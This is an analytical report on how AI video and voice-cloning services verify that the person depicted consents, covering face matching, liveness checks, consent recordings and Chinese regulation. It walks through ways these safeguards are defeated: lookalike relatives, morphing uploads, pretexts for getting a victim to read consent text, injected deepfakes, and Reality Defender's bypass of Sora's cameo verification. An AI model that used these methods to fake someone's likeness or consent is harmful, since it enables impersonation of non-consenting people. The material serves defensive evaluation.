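### Twins and lookalikes

ByteDance's matching rule accepts a new picture that looks enough like the verified person, even if it shows someone else. Suppose the colleague's sister, who looks very much like the colleague, verifies herself, receives a Group ID, and uploads the colleague's photograph with it. The photograph may well clear the threshold. If it does, the sister can make videos from it without anyone having asked the colleague.

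An identical twin would succeed almost every time. Face recognition generally can't separate identical twins, because two photographs of one twin may differ more from each other than from a photograph of the other twin. A threshold strict enough to keep the other twin out would also reject many of the user's own pictures. Even with a passport check, ByteDance would know which twin had enrolled but not which twin was in the uploaded photograph.

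A large service will have many unrelated lookalikes, but they are rarely a practical threat. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with a million verified women of the colleague's age and ethnicity would have about 100 who could activate her photograph. Most of them have never heard of her, and a requester would have trouble finding one to recruit. The people who both resemble the colleague and have a reason to depict her are mostly relatives.

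ByteDance limits impersonation by comparing each upload with the original verification. If it used the most recently accepted picture instead, a requester could start with his own face and upload a series of altered photographs, each with a face slightly more like another person's, until the software accepted a real photograph of that person.

Google's avatars and Sora's cameos handle lookalikes better because they generate from the recording. If the sister enrols, the video shows the sister, and people who know both women can probably tell. This makes little practical difference for identical twins, since a video of one is also a convincing video of the other.

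### What the likeness is attached to

| | Sora cameo | Google avatar | Seedance verified route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captures | Short video with head turns and spoken numbers | Face and voice recording; head turns and random numbers in Gemini | Portrait, then a liveness session |
| Compares | No second face needed | No second face needed | Each new upload with the original verification |
| Stores | Reusable face and voice | Recordings, deleted after three years without use | Reference for the verified face |
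| Issues | A character that prompts can tag | An avatar; Gemini prompts call it by username | A Group ID and an Asset ID |
| Attaches the likeness to | The account | The account | The face, through the Group ID |

Tying a likeness to an account limits who can generate it, but the enrolled face may belong to whoever held the phone. If the service ties the likeness to a face instead, it limits which pictures it will accept, though the person pictured may not control the Group ID. The strongest arrangement would be for the colleague to enrol through her own account and for the requester to ask her for access. Sora and Gemini both support this through sharing, although neither seems to check that an account's face belongs to its owner.

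The phone session is an even weaker link. Google's QR code connects the recording phone to the signed-in computer, and ByteDance's web link connects the liveness check to the uploaded portrait. Both show that the recording was made for a particular request, but not who was holding the phone.

None of the three companies describes linking these recordings to a legal identity. A live face proves that someone with that face was present, but it does not establish her name. To match the face to a name, the service needs a record that already pairs them, such as a passport or a gallery, or a person who can vouch for her.

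The missing name matters mainly when a victim needs to know whom to sue or when viewers rely on a name, as they might when Gemini users call up an avatar by typing someone's username.

### China's consent rules

Chinese law treats the requester's identity and the subject's consent differently. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers generated and altered media, including face swaps and cloned voices. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card number, and bars them from offering publishing services to unverified users.

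Article 14 requires a provider that offers tools for editing faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person depicted and obtain their separate consent. Separate consent means agreement to this particular use of the data, so a clause in the general terms doesn't count. The provider only has to prompt the user to get consent, and the article doesn't require it to check whether the user did. A tick-box with the right wording might meet the requirement, and ByteDance's liveness check goes well beyond it.

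On 3 April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed more detailed rules for "digital virtual humans", which are virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. The draft would require separate consent before anyone uses sensitive personal information for modelling or image generation, and a guardian's consent for children under 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). It would also require that information to be deleted if the person withdraws consent.

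The lawyer Huang, advising retailers in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, points out that the consent duty in Article 7 of the draft applies to any organisation or individual. A company could not assume that an existing endorsement contract allowed it to build a performer's digital double. Huang also sees a difficulty where an agency signs for its performers, because each performer has to give separate consent. Live enrolment would help, since an agent cannot pass a face check on a performer's behalf.

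A note on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, suggests that the consent rule may extend to "lookalike" spokespeople. That would make the legal test broader than a face match. An advertiser that enrolled a consenting actor's face could still need permission from the celebrity the actor resembles.

The draft would also ban using digital humans to evade face or voice recognition, according to Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes*. On that wording, fooling a liveness check with a synthetic face would be a violation regardless of the video produced. The penalties are modest for a large company. The top fine is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), and CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) notes that the upper range applies only to violations that endanger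 life and health with harmful consequences. The draft also allows the service to be suspended, which would probably worry ByteDance more.

The rules still appear to be a draft. Public comment closed on 6 May 2026, and on 5 August the law professor Chen (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, was still urging the government to put them into effect soon. They could be confused with a separate measure that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, that measure governs services that simulate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and emotional dependence is among the main problems it addresses.

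Chinese courts can act without waiting for the draft. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that prohibit creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of another person's face or voice without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). This rule would probably cover the sister who gets the colleague's photograph past a face match, since people who know the colleague would recognise the colleague in the replica. The guidelines also make a provider liable if it learns that its system has generated infringing content and fails to act in time. That gives companies a reason to respond to complaints, but much less reason to check consent before generating anything.

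## Matching a speaker before cloning a voice

If the requester supplies the colleague's voicemail greeting and asks for an audio message, the service has no face to compare. It has to work out from sound alone whose voice it received and whether she agreed.

The greeting is probably long enough to clone from. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech system that makes instant clones from 3 to 30 seconds of audio. In tests, the clones sounded more like the speaker as the sample grew from 5 seconds to 20 or 30, but much longer samples made the speech break down. A person with half a minute of speech online is therefore about as exposed to this kind of cloning as a person with hours of it.

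People who know a voice can recognise a clone of it. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) played 65 people a virtual character speaking in the cloned voice of an online creator they followed. In their comments, listeners mentioned recognising the voice 17 times, often adding that it differed from the real one. They had just been thinking about that creator and were listening carefully, so a relative who picks up an unexpected call on a bad line would probably notice fewer flaws.

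### Three designs

In the most common design, the speaker reads a fixed statement that she owns the voice and agrees to a synthetic copy. The service compares that reading with the source audio, the recording it will clone from. This stops a requester from reading the statement himself and submitting a colleague's voicemail as the source audio, because the two voices don't match. He also can't use the voicemail for both recordings, because the colleague never says the statement in it.

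Because the sentence never changes, someone with an old recording of the colleague reading it can pair that with any other recording of her. OpenAI lets customers use one consent recording for several voices by the same actor, so a studio can easily try different samples. Microsoft has the speaker say her own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company doesn't work for another.

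A service can instead issue a new random text each time and require the speaker to read it within minutes. Like the random numbers in Sora's enrolment, the text stops an attacker from reusing an old recording but doesn't express consent. The requester could ask the colleague to read it "to test the microphone", an excuse that would be much harder to use if the text were a sentence about synthetic voices.

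The third design doesn't use separate source audio. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents a demonstration in which a language model writes two new sentences for each session. One states consent and names the cloning model, and the other adds a variety of sounds. The speaker reads both, software checks the words, and the system clones the voice from that same recording. The requester therefore can't submit the voicemail as source audio, and if he reads the sentences himself, the system clones his own voice.

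This design needs no speaker comparison, so it has no threshold to set and no problem with similar-sounding speakers. However, the clone depends on a few seconds of someone reading aloud, perhaps into a laptop. Hugging Face notes that developers could change the code to accept other recordings that the speaker consents to, but they would then need the comparison again. It also recommends accepting sound only from a microphone. It concedes that someone could generate the phrase with another speech system, which is a weakness of all three designs.

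| What the requester tries | Fixed sentence and speaker match | Random text and speaker match | Clone made from a newly worded consent recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the text himself and supplies her voicemail | Refused | Refused | Gets a clone of his own voice |
| Supplies an old recording of her consent | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Gets her to read the text under a pretext | Accepted if she ignores the wording | Accepted | Accepted if she ignores the wording |

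### From a reading to a score

A check with a random text and a speaker match has two parts, one for the words and one for the voice.

Suppose the service asks the speaker to read "The grey bus left the harbour before seven with four empty seats." Speech recognition software transcribes the reading, and the service counts the words it would have to change, add or delete to match the prompt. Dividing that count by the number of words in the prompt gives the word error rate. If the software transcribes "harbour" as "harder", the rate is one error in 12 words, or 8.3%. A service might allow 25%, which is three errors. If someone played a recording of her voicemail greeting instead, nearly every word would be wrong.

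To compare the voices, the service computes embeddings of the reading and the source audio, as it would for two faces. Developers train the neural network on many speakers saying different things, so that the embedding depends on the voice and as little as possible on the words. The service then computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

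The top line multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar voices.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the source audio have the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. Here are three invented readings, all with the right words:

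| Who reads | Embedding | Calculation | Score | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colleague, in a quiet room | (4, 3, 0) | 10 / (3 × 5) | 0.67 | Accept | Accept |
| Her sister | (3, 6, −2) | 11 / (3 × 7) | 0.52 | Accept | Refuse |
| The colleague, in a noisy café | (6, 3, −2) | 8 / (3 × 7) | 0.38 | Refuse | Refuse |

No threshold accepts the colleague's recording from the café and rejects her sister's. The service can set the threshold at 0.60 and ask the colleague to record again somewhere quiet, which is easy for her and doesn't help her sister. It can also reject a recording that is too noisy or too short before comparing voices, so that the colleague learns what went wrong.

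Some services report the reason for a refusal. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* lists the separate error codes that developers get for a misread phrase, the wrong speaker and an unusable recording. These codes save honest users time, but an impostor can also use them to learn whether to work on the words or the voice. A service that gives reasons should therefore limit the number of attempts.

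### Alania-2

Alania-2 is a useful example because its developers published the threshold and error rates of their check. They work for PatientDesk AI, which sells access to the system. For a "professional clone", a customer uploads one to five minutes of speech, and the company trains an adapter for that voice in about two minutes.

Before the service clones a voice, the voice's owner must read a random Turkish sentence aloud in the browser. The service draws the sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. The company's speech recogniser must recognise the sentence, and the voice must score at least 0.45 when compared with the uploaded recordings.

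Saygili and colleagues tested the comparison on 13 consenting speakers, with 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. They report that the threshold rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs. In one live test, a different speaker scored 0.20, and the system refused the reading within three seconds.

The acceptance figure corresponds to 11 of the 2,460 pairs, or about 1 in 220. That is about 45 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that NIST sets for biometric comparison at login. A requester who recruited strangers at random to read the sentence would need about 150 for an even chance of success, so strangers are not a serious threat. Relatives with similar voices are more worrying, and a test on 13 speakers can't establish how often they would pass.

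The 0.5% rejection rate is harder to interpret, because a single rejection among 84 genuine pairs would already be 1.2%. The figure can't be a simple count, and may come from a curve drawn through the scores. Even if every genuine pair passed, the true rate could be several times higher than 0.5%, since a system that rejects 3.5% of genuine readings would still pass 84 in a row about one time in 20.

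PatientDesk's service also refuses to synthesise any sentence that a speaker is currently being asked to read. Otherwise a requester could make an instant clone of the colleague's voice and use it to generate the sentence. In the paper's quality tests, instant clones had an average similarity of about 0.66 to real recordings of the same speaker. If the check uses the same kind of embedding, the cloned reading would easily pass the 0.45 threshold.

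The authors acknowledge that instant clones are the largest gap. Every user must state that the speaker consents, and the company stores that statement with the voice, but instant clones have no other safeguard against misuse. The stricter procedure, which includes a live reading, protects only professional clones, which averaged 0.77 in similarity in the paper's tests. A requester who skips the live reading loses some fidelity but can still produce a convincing voicemail.

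The paper lists two further gaps. PatientDesk doesn't yet watermark its audio, and its only specific rule on public figures is that users need consent. The authors plan to add watermarks and live verification for instant clones.

The company is more careful with the biometric data. It asks for separate consent to the voice comparison, computes speaker embeddings in memory without storing them, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training.

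### Rules at the larger providers

OpenAI offers voice cloning from recordings only to eligible customers. It publishes its consent sentence in 16 languages and rejects recordings that depart from the script. The customer uploads one recording of the sentence and a separate voice sample of up to 60 seconds, and the voices in the two files must match.

Microsoft accepts a consent statement that is either uploaded or recorded in its web portal, and uses it to verify that the consenting speaker is also the speaker in the training data. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* sets the same rule for its larger, studio-style voices. According to a description of the company's data handling, Microsoft may compare the statement with randomly chosen audio from the training set. Random selection makes it harder to hide another person's voice among many files. Suppose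 80% of the clips are the colleague's and the requester puts a few of his own first. Checking only the first clip could miss the colleague's voice, but five randomly chosen clips would all be the requester's only about once in 3,000 tries.

Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* uses a fixed consent statement that is almost identical to OpenAI's except for the company's name. The consent statement and the reference sample can each last up to 10 seconds, and the customer should record them in the same surroundings. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* describes a similar feature for its Gemini models, which takes reference audio and consent audio. Google Cloud was more selective with an older custom-voice product and reviewed each customer's intended use.

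ElevenLabs requires a live reading for its professional clones. The company's *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells users who have used up their attempts to wait 24 hours or ask support to reset them. It also advises them to speak in the style of the uploaded audio and match its sound. This is sensible because similarity scores vary with delivery. Saygili and colleagues found that Alania-2's speech normally scored about 0.91 against the plain version of a voice, but only 0.64 to 0.80 when they asked for a particular speaking style.

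Developers can also submit the ElevenLabs reading as a file, according to the company's *Verify PVC verification captcha*. The service then can't confirm that anyone spoke into a microphone, so the protection comes from the wording of the prompt. In 2025, Consumer Reports got past the declaration of consent for ElevenLabs' cheaper instant clone.

Speechify has changed its rules most. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America complained about Speechify's tick-box and unenforced script. On 13 August the company announced that it would end the old consent route in its developer interface, which required only a name and an email address, and it did so on 23 September. Developers now have to submit a recording of the speaker reading a single-use phrase. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* explains that the company checks this recording against both the phrase and the voice being cloned.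 The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, though Speechify described the old route only as a safety liability. Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any made with a stranger's recording and a false name.

xAI's *Custom Voices*, a launch announcement, describes a spoken passphrase followed by a comparison of speaker embeddings. It promises that users can't clone a voice from an existing recording. A developer guide of the same name, xAI's *Custom Voices*, describes an interface for enterprise customers in which the only required field is an audio file of up to 120 seconds. Perhaps xAI verifies those customers' speakers in some other way, but the documented request has no place for a passphrase.

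| Provider | What the speaker reads | How the reading arrives | Documented comparison with the source voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Fixed sentence | Uploaded file | Yes |
| Microsoft | Fixed sentence with the speaker's and company's names | Uploaded file or portal recording | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Fixed sentence | Stored audio file | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs, professional clones | Lines the service supplies | Microphone, or a file from a developer | Implied by its advice to match the uploaded audio |
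| Speechify, developer interface | Single-use phrase | Uploaded file | Yes |
| xAI, web console | Passphrase | Live recording | Yes |

Of these companies, only PatientDesk gives error rates for its comparison in the documents above. Customers of the others can't tell from these documents whether the check wrongly accepts one impostor in 200 or one in 20,000.

Some providers also restrict cloning by location. According to its changelog, Speechify (2026) refuses cloning requests from certain jurisdictions, based on the internet address that sends the request. If an app's server sends the request, the check uses the server's address instead of the user's. In its May 2026 guide, xAI limited cloning to the United States except Illinois, probably because Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, including voiceprints.

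### People who have lost their voice

The people with the strongest reason to clone a voice may be unable to pass the check. Suppose the colleague develops motor neurone disease (ALS) and can no longer speak. She has years of home videos and wants her communication device to sound like her. She can't read a fixed or random sentence aloud, and a clone built from a new recording would not restore her old voice.

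xAI's announcement illustrates the conflict. It advertises personalised voices for people who have lost the ability to speak, on the same page as the promise that nobody can clone from an existing recording. Both can be true only if the person recorded herself in time.

Recording early is the simplest solution for people who get some warning. The colleague could give her consent and a good sample soon after the diagnosis, while her speech still matches her older recordings. She would have to check how long the service keeps the voice. Google deletes a stored Gemini voice after a year without use, and she might not need it for several years.

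Otherwise a person has to review the case. Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a copy of the documentation for ElevenLabs' developer tools, includes a request for manual verification with supporting documents. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, ElevenLabs runs a programme that aims to provide a million voices to people with permanent speech loss, and patients and clinicians can apply directly.

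When an applicant can't speak, a reviewer has to confirm that she agrees now and that the old recordings are of her. A doctor's letter supports her need for a voice but proves neither point. She could agree on a video call by typing or using an eye tracker. A home video would help with the recordings because it shows a face and a voice together, and the reviewer could compare that face with hers on the call. This takes staff time, and if a service lets applicants skip the live reading, impostors could falsely claim that they can't speak. It still seems better than refusing everyone who can't speak.

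### Speech impairments, children and less-supported languages

Some people can speak but fail the transcription step. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial speech recognition has word error rates above 70% on deaf-accented speech, even for highly intelligible speakers. That rate would produce eight or nine errors in the 12-word sentence about the bus. A service that allows three errors would refuse the speaker almost every time, and OpenAI's rule is stricter because it allows no departure from the script.

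Atemnkeng and colleagues explain why such users might want a clone. Some find speaking exhausting and would like a faithful copy of their own voice, while others want one that strangers understand more easily. They may also be unable to judge by ear whether the result sounds right. A fair check could keep the speaker comparison but have a person assess the words, or it could allow consent in sign language on video. The speaker comparison may be less reliable for unusual speech, so it would need testing.

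A parent can consent to the cloning of a child's voice, but the parent's own voice won't match the sample. The child can read the consent sentence and pass, but a seven-year-old's statement that she owns her voice and consents to a synthetic model means little. A service that allowed children's voices would need a reading from the child, consent from the parent and evidence that they are related. OpenAI avoids the problem for voices that customers create from a written description by allowing only adult voices. Such a rule is hard to enforce on recordings because software can only estimate age from a voice. Children's voices also change, so a recording from age ten may not match the same person at sixteen.

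Language affects both parts of the check. Gemini's main speech model can generate speech in more than 130 languages, while OpenAI has consent sentences in 16, not including Turkish. Microsoft requires the statement to be in the language of the training data, which makes the voice comparison fairer but excludes speakers of any language without an approved text. ElevenLabs lets users choose the language of the verification prompt.

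Translating the consent sentence into another language is easier than checking a recording of it. If speech recognition is poor in that language, honest speakers fail because the system misrecognizes their words, as it does with deaf speakers. A speaker model trained mostly on English may also score equally similar voices differently in another language, so a threshold that works in English could be too strict or too loose elsewhere. PatientDesk set its threshold using recordings from its own speakers. For a language with few recorded speakers, a provider might struggle to find even 13 people for such a test.

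## Spoofing the checks with recordings and deepfakes

An enrolment session or a spoken consent statement protects the colleague only if the service receives her real face or voice and she wants what the session or statement authorises. A dishonest requester can attack at four points, each of which needs a different defence.

| Failure | Where it enters | What the service wrongly assumes | Main defence |
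| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation attack | In front of the camera or microphone | A live person is there | Liveness check |
| Injection attack | Between the device and the service's software | The signal comes from a real camera or microphone | Checks on the device and camera |
| Synthetic voice reading the consent text | In the audio | Only the colleague can say new words in her voice | Detection of synthetic speech, or confirmation through another channel |
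| Deceived or coerced subject | In the colleague's own decision | Anyone who completes the session agrees to the result | Clear wording, and a notice she can read in private |

The rows overlap a little, since a synthetic voice has to reach the service through a loudspeaker or as injected audio. Synthetic voices have their own row because asking the speaker to read a random text stops old recordings but not a synthetic voice, which can read any text. Consumer Reports carried out a very simple presentation attack when it played an employee's recording to Resemble AI.

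### The Reality Defender test of Sora

An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that Sora's cameo feature was "fully opt-in, backed by video-and-audio verification." Reality Defender got past that verification within 24 hours of the app's launch on 30 September 2025, according to its chief executive (Colman, in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*).

The researchers collected public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and media interviews. They used it to copy those people's faces and voices, and the copies followed an operator's movements and speech in real time. Sora prompted the operator to turn their head, say some numbers and confirm aloud that they weren't impersonating anyone, and it accepted the responses. The team repeated this with several identities, and Colman reports that every attempt succeeded.

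Colman doesn't name the people or give the number of attempts. A single success shows that an impostor could beat the check, but estimating the success rate requires the number of attempts. If the team made three attempts, a spoof that works only 37% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all of them. By the same reasoning, ten successes in ten attempts would point to a rate of at least 74%. It is also unclear whether the team showed the fakes to a phone's camera or injected them, so we can't tell from the test which defence OpenAI needed to improve.

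Reality Defender had a commercial interest in the result. Colman argues that companies building generators can't police their own output, and ends by inviting readers to try Reality Defender's detection tool. The tool reportedly flagged every fake with over 95% confidence, but Colman doesn't report how often it flags genuine videos. Without that figure, the result doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish fakes from genuine videos.

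OpenAI replied in a TIME article, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025). A spokesperson said that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to try to bypass the protections and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora, but did not dispute the result. Colman told the magazine that the tools were off the shelf and that "any smart 10th grader" could figure them out. Both sides had an interest in how they described the effort, since a difficult attack reflects better on OpenAI and an easy one helps Reality Defender sell its product. Sora has since closed, so nobody can repeat the test.

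### Fakes shown to a real camera

Liveness checks against presentation attacks are either active or passive. Active checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the picture.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Paravision (2026), one of the competing companies, reports that the test involved 645 volunteers and three phone models. The attacks ranged from printouts and screen replays to masks and cutout photographs to expensive fakes that needed specialised hardware.

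Most systems let through too many fakes. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems and only one of the 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. Just two systems met all the minimum standards, including the one for accepting genuine users. Three companies have published their names:

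| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Up to 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |

None of the attacks in this test succeeded against Identy, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, but the company exceeded the department's 5% limit on refusing genuine users by one percentage point. The department published its results without company names, so these three companies presumably identified themselves because they wanted customers to know how they did. Paravision puts the error rate of the next-best passive system at eight times its own, or roughly 14%. For comparison, NIST requires remote identity checks to accept fewer than 7% of presentation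 attacks.

A liveness check also has to accept the colleague when she enrols at home in the evening. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, again with three phones. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine kept refusals below 3% on every phone. Four did so when an app took the picture without staff help, and only one did in near darkness. One system refused almost nobody in office lighting but 66% of iPhone users in the dark.

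Howard and colleagues measured only wrongful refusals, not how many fakes got through. But a service that gets complaints from people in dim rooms will be tempted to loosen its threshold, which could let more fakes through.

### Fakes fed past the camera

Injection attacks often use a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a physical camera. A good score against presentation attacks is little evidence that a system can resist injection attacks. All three classes of attack in the rally were presentation attacks, and the international standard for testing defenses against them doesn't cover virtual cameras.

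NIST warns that comparing faces doesn't prevent injection. It requires identity services to look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a tampered device, and to analyse the submitted media for forgery. Certification has only recently begun to cover injection detection. In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, published criteria that include it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

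In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested an active check against injected face swaps at Brno University of Technology. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 using one of two real-time programs to appear as someone else. The check required random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand, while software examined the video for flaws. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

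The actions helped because a face swap shows more flaws when the face moves, not because an impostor would find them hard to perform. When given a random fake session and a random genuine one, the detector rated the fake as more suspicious 87.8% of the time when people sat still and 98.8% of the time across the requested actions. Reality Defender's operators also turned their heads, but a head turn adds little unless the service checks the moving face for flaws.

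Turning the head seemed to make fakes easier to detect than smiling did, although six volunteers are too few to rank the actions reliably. One program's fakes were harder to detect when volunteers covered their faces than when they sat still, probably because the researchers had switched on a feature that handles objects in front of the face. A service that chose its actions from an older study could therefore include one that no longer works.

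Attackers in the study also responded more slowly. The median time to satisfy a prompt was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks, depending on the program. Response time alone is weak evidence, since faster hardware would shrink the gap and some honest people respond slowly. The study also excluded sessions that timed out and did not count them, so its error rates cover only completed sessions.

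Another approach examines the camera rather than the face. A physical camera usually takes a moment to change its resolution, while a virtual one may respond at once or report a change that it never made. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), who work for the identity-verification company Verigram, trained a model on such differences using 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. When they set the model to let through 10% of attacks, it refused 14.6% of genuine cameras. It refused 68.3% when set to let through 1% of attacks, and 91.7% when set to let through 0.1%.

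They recommend using the model as one layer among several, and report that more training data improved it. Adding layers stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. If a service combined the 10% setting with the Brno check, and their errors were independent, about 0.28% of attacks would pass both (0.10 × 0.028), but about 24% of genuine users would fail at least one (1 − 0.854 × 0.889).

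### Synthetic voices reading the consent text

The service has to rely on the voice comparison or a synthetic speech detector to catch a cloned voice. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*.

In one study, researchers cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then used a speaker verification model to compare the clones with the real speakers, at a threshold that accepts an ordinary impostor only once in 10,000 tries. Depending on the cloning system, 43.1%, 56.2% or 82.7% of the clones passed. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the paper describes a model the researchers trained themselves on public recordings, so a particular company's check could do better or worse. The clones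 were also made from far more speech than a voicemail greeting would supply.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The clones had average similarity scores of 0.56 to 0.68, while genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold high enough to refuse most of the clones would also refuse the colleague on many days.

A detector for synthetic speech did much better on fakes from the same three systems that had supplied its training data. When set to make both kinds of mistake equally often, it misjudged 0.83% of fakes and 0.83% of genuine recordings. On speech from eight newer systems, the error rate rose to 24.84%, so the detector would pass about a quarter of fakes and flag about a quarter of honest speakers. That test used only 326 recordings, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

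Background noise also raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, although training on noisy audio brought it down to 2.55%. Providers can't easily prepare in the same way for speech generators that don't exist yet.

In its rules for logging in, NIST bans voice comparison outright, yet for several voice-cloning companies it is the main evidence of consent.

### A real subject who is deceived or coerced

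If the colleague completes the session herself, liveness checks, camera checks and face comparisons should all pass, and their results will be correct. But her participation doesn't prove that she agreed to the use of her likeness. A requester might have told her that the session was for a staff badge, or might be standing next to her and insisting.

NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives an example of social engineering in which someone submits identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. A fake job application would also work well against a consent check, since applicants expect to record themselves and have a reason to follow instructions.

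NIST's suggested defences include warning users about common schemes, offering in-person sessions, training staff to notice distress or coercion, and sending a notice to an address that the service has validated. The notice has to name the service, give the date, and explain how to report that the recipient did not take part. When the consent is for a likeness, the notice should also state what the session allows. For example, "You have let this account make videos of you" would alert someone who thought she was getting a staff badge.

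A notice works better against deception than coercion. A deceived colleague can act once she reads it, but a controlling partner may read the victim's messages. A trained person on a video call might notice someone off camera prompting the person being asked for consent. Such a call is expensive, but it might be reasonable for a studio that wants to license an actor's voice.

### Can a tool that copies a person pass as that person?

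Making a convincing video of the colleague and faking her consent both require reproducing her face or voice. If one tool can do both, the check won't stop anyone who has that tool. Both also use the same source material, so the files the requester uploads for the video may be all he needs to fake her consent.

This circularity argument is fairly strong for voices because a consent statement lasts only a few seconds, many services accept it as a file, and an impostor can generate several versions and submit the best one.

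Live video checks are harder to spoof. A generator that takes minutes to render a clip can't respond to the check's prompt within seconds, so the impostor needs real-time software, which leaves more flaws in the video. A detector can pick up many of those flaws, as one did in the Brno experiment, though it may do worse on new tools.

Someone who can already fake the colleague live may still gain from fooling the service. Passing a check takes only a few seconds of a face looking into a camera, so a mediocre fake can be enough. The service can then turn those seconds into a polished video of her in any setting, and viewers may trust it more because the service claims to verify people. The objection that the check fails mainly against people it could never have stopped, because they don't need the service, is therefore only partly right.

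The argument also applies only to checks that judge how a person looks or sounds. A perfect copy of the colleague's face wouldn't help the requester pass a check that requires the colleague's phone or one that detects virtual cameras.

**Trusted camera hardware.** A phone can keep a secret key in protected hardware and use it to sign a statement about the device and the app running on it. NIST recommends either this process, called device attestation, or authenticating the camera itself. If the whole path from the camera is secure, an injected deepfake fails however realistic it is. The impostor can still point the camera at a screen, so the service also needs a liveness check. The best commercial systems usually catch this kind of attack, known as a presentation attack. Requiring trusted hardware disadvantages people with old or unsupported devices.

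Pictures can also be traced to a particular camera, because small differences between the pixels in its sensor leave the same faint noise pattern in every picture. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), deepfake videos passed a liveness check but failed a test of this pattern. The liveness check was a simple in-house program that looked for blinking and eye movements, so passing it proves little. The pattern test also needs earlier pictures from the same camera. A bank may have these for a returning customer, but a video service won't have them for someone it has never dealt with.

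Content Credentials attach a signed record of origin to a picture or video. Ostrovsky reports that some Canon and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone support them. A service could require a signed portrait, which would be good evidence that a camera took it and that nobody had altered it since. However, the requester could take a signed photograph of a colleague at lunch, or of a picture of her on a screen, without her consent. Farid (2025), in *This Month in Generative AI*, recommends both Content Credentials and detection services. He advises the group that promotes the credentials, and he co-founded a company that sells detection.

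The service can message the colleague through a separate channel and wait for her to approve the request, which an impostor can't do with a deepfake alone. NIST's rules require confirmation codes to have at least six random digits and to expire after 10 minutes if sent to a phone or 24 hours if sent by email. The difficulty is finding the right address, because a dishonest requester would supply his own. A workplace video tool could take her email address from the company directory, which the requester doesn't control. A public app would first have to establish who she is, and then find a contact that belongs to her.

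A code can also fail if the person depicted reads it out to someone who claims to need it. An approval page that shows the photograph, the script and the requester's name would be safer.

### What limits on attempts change

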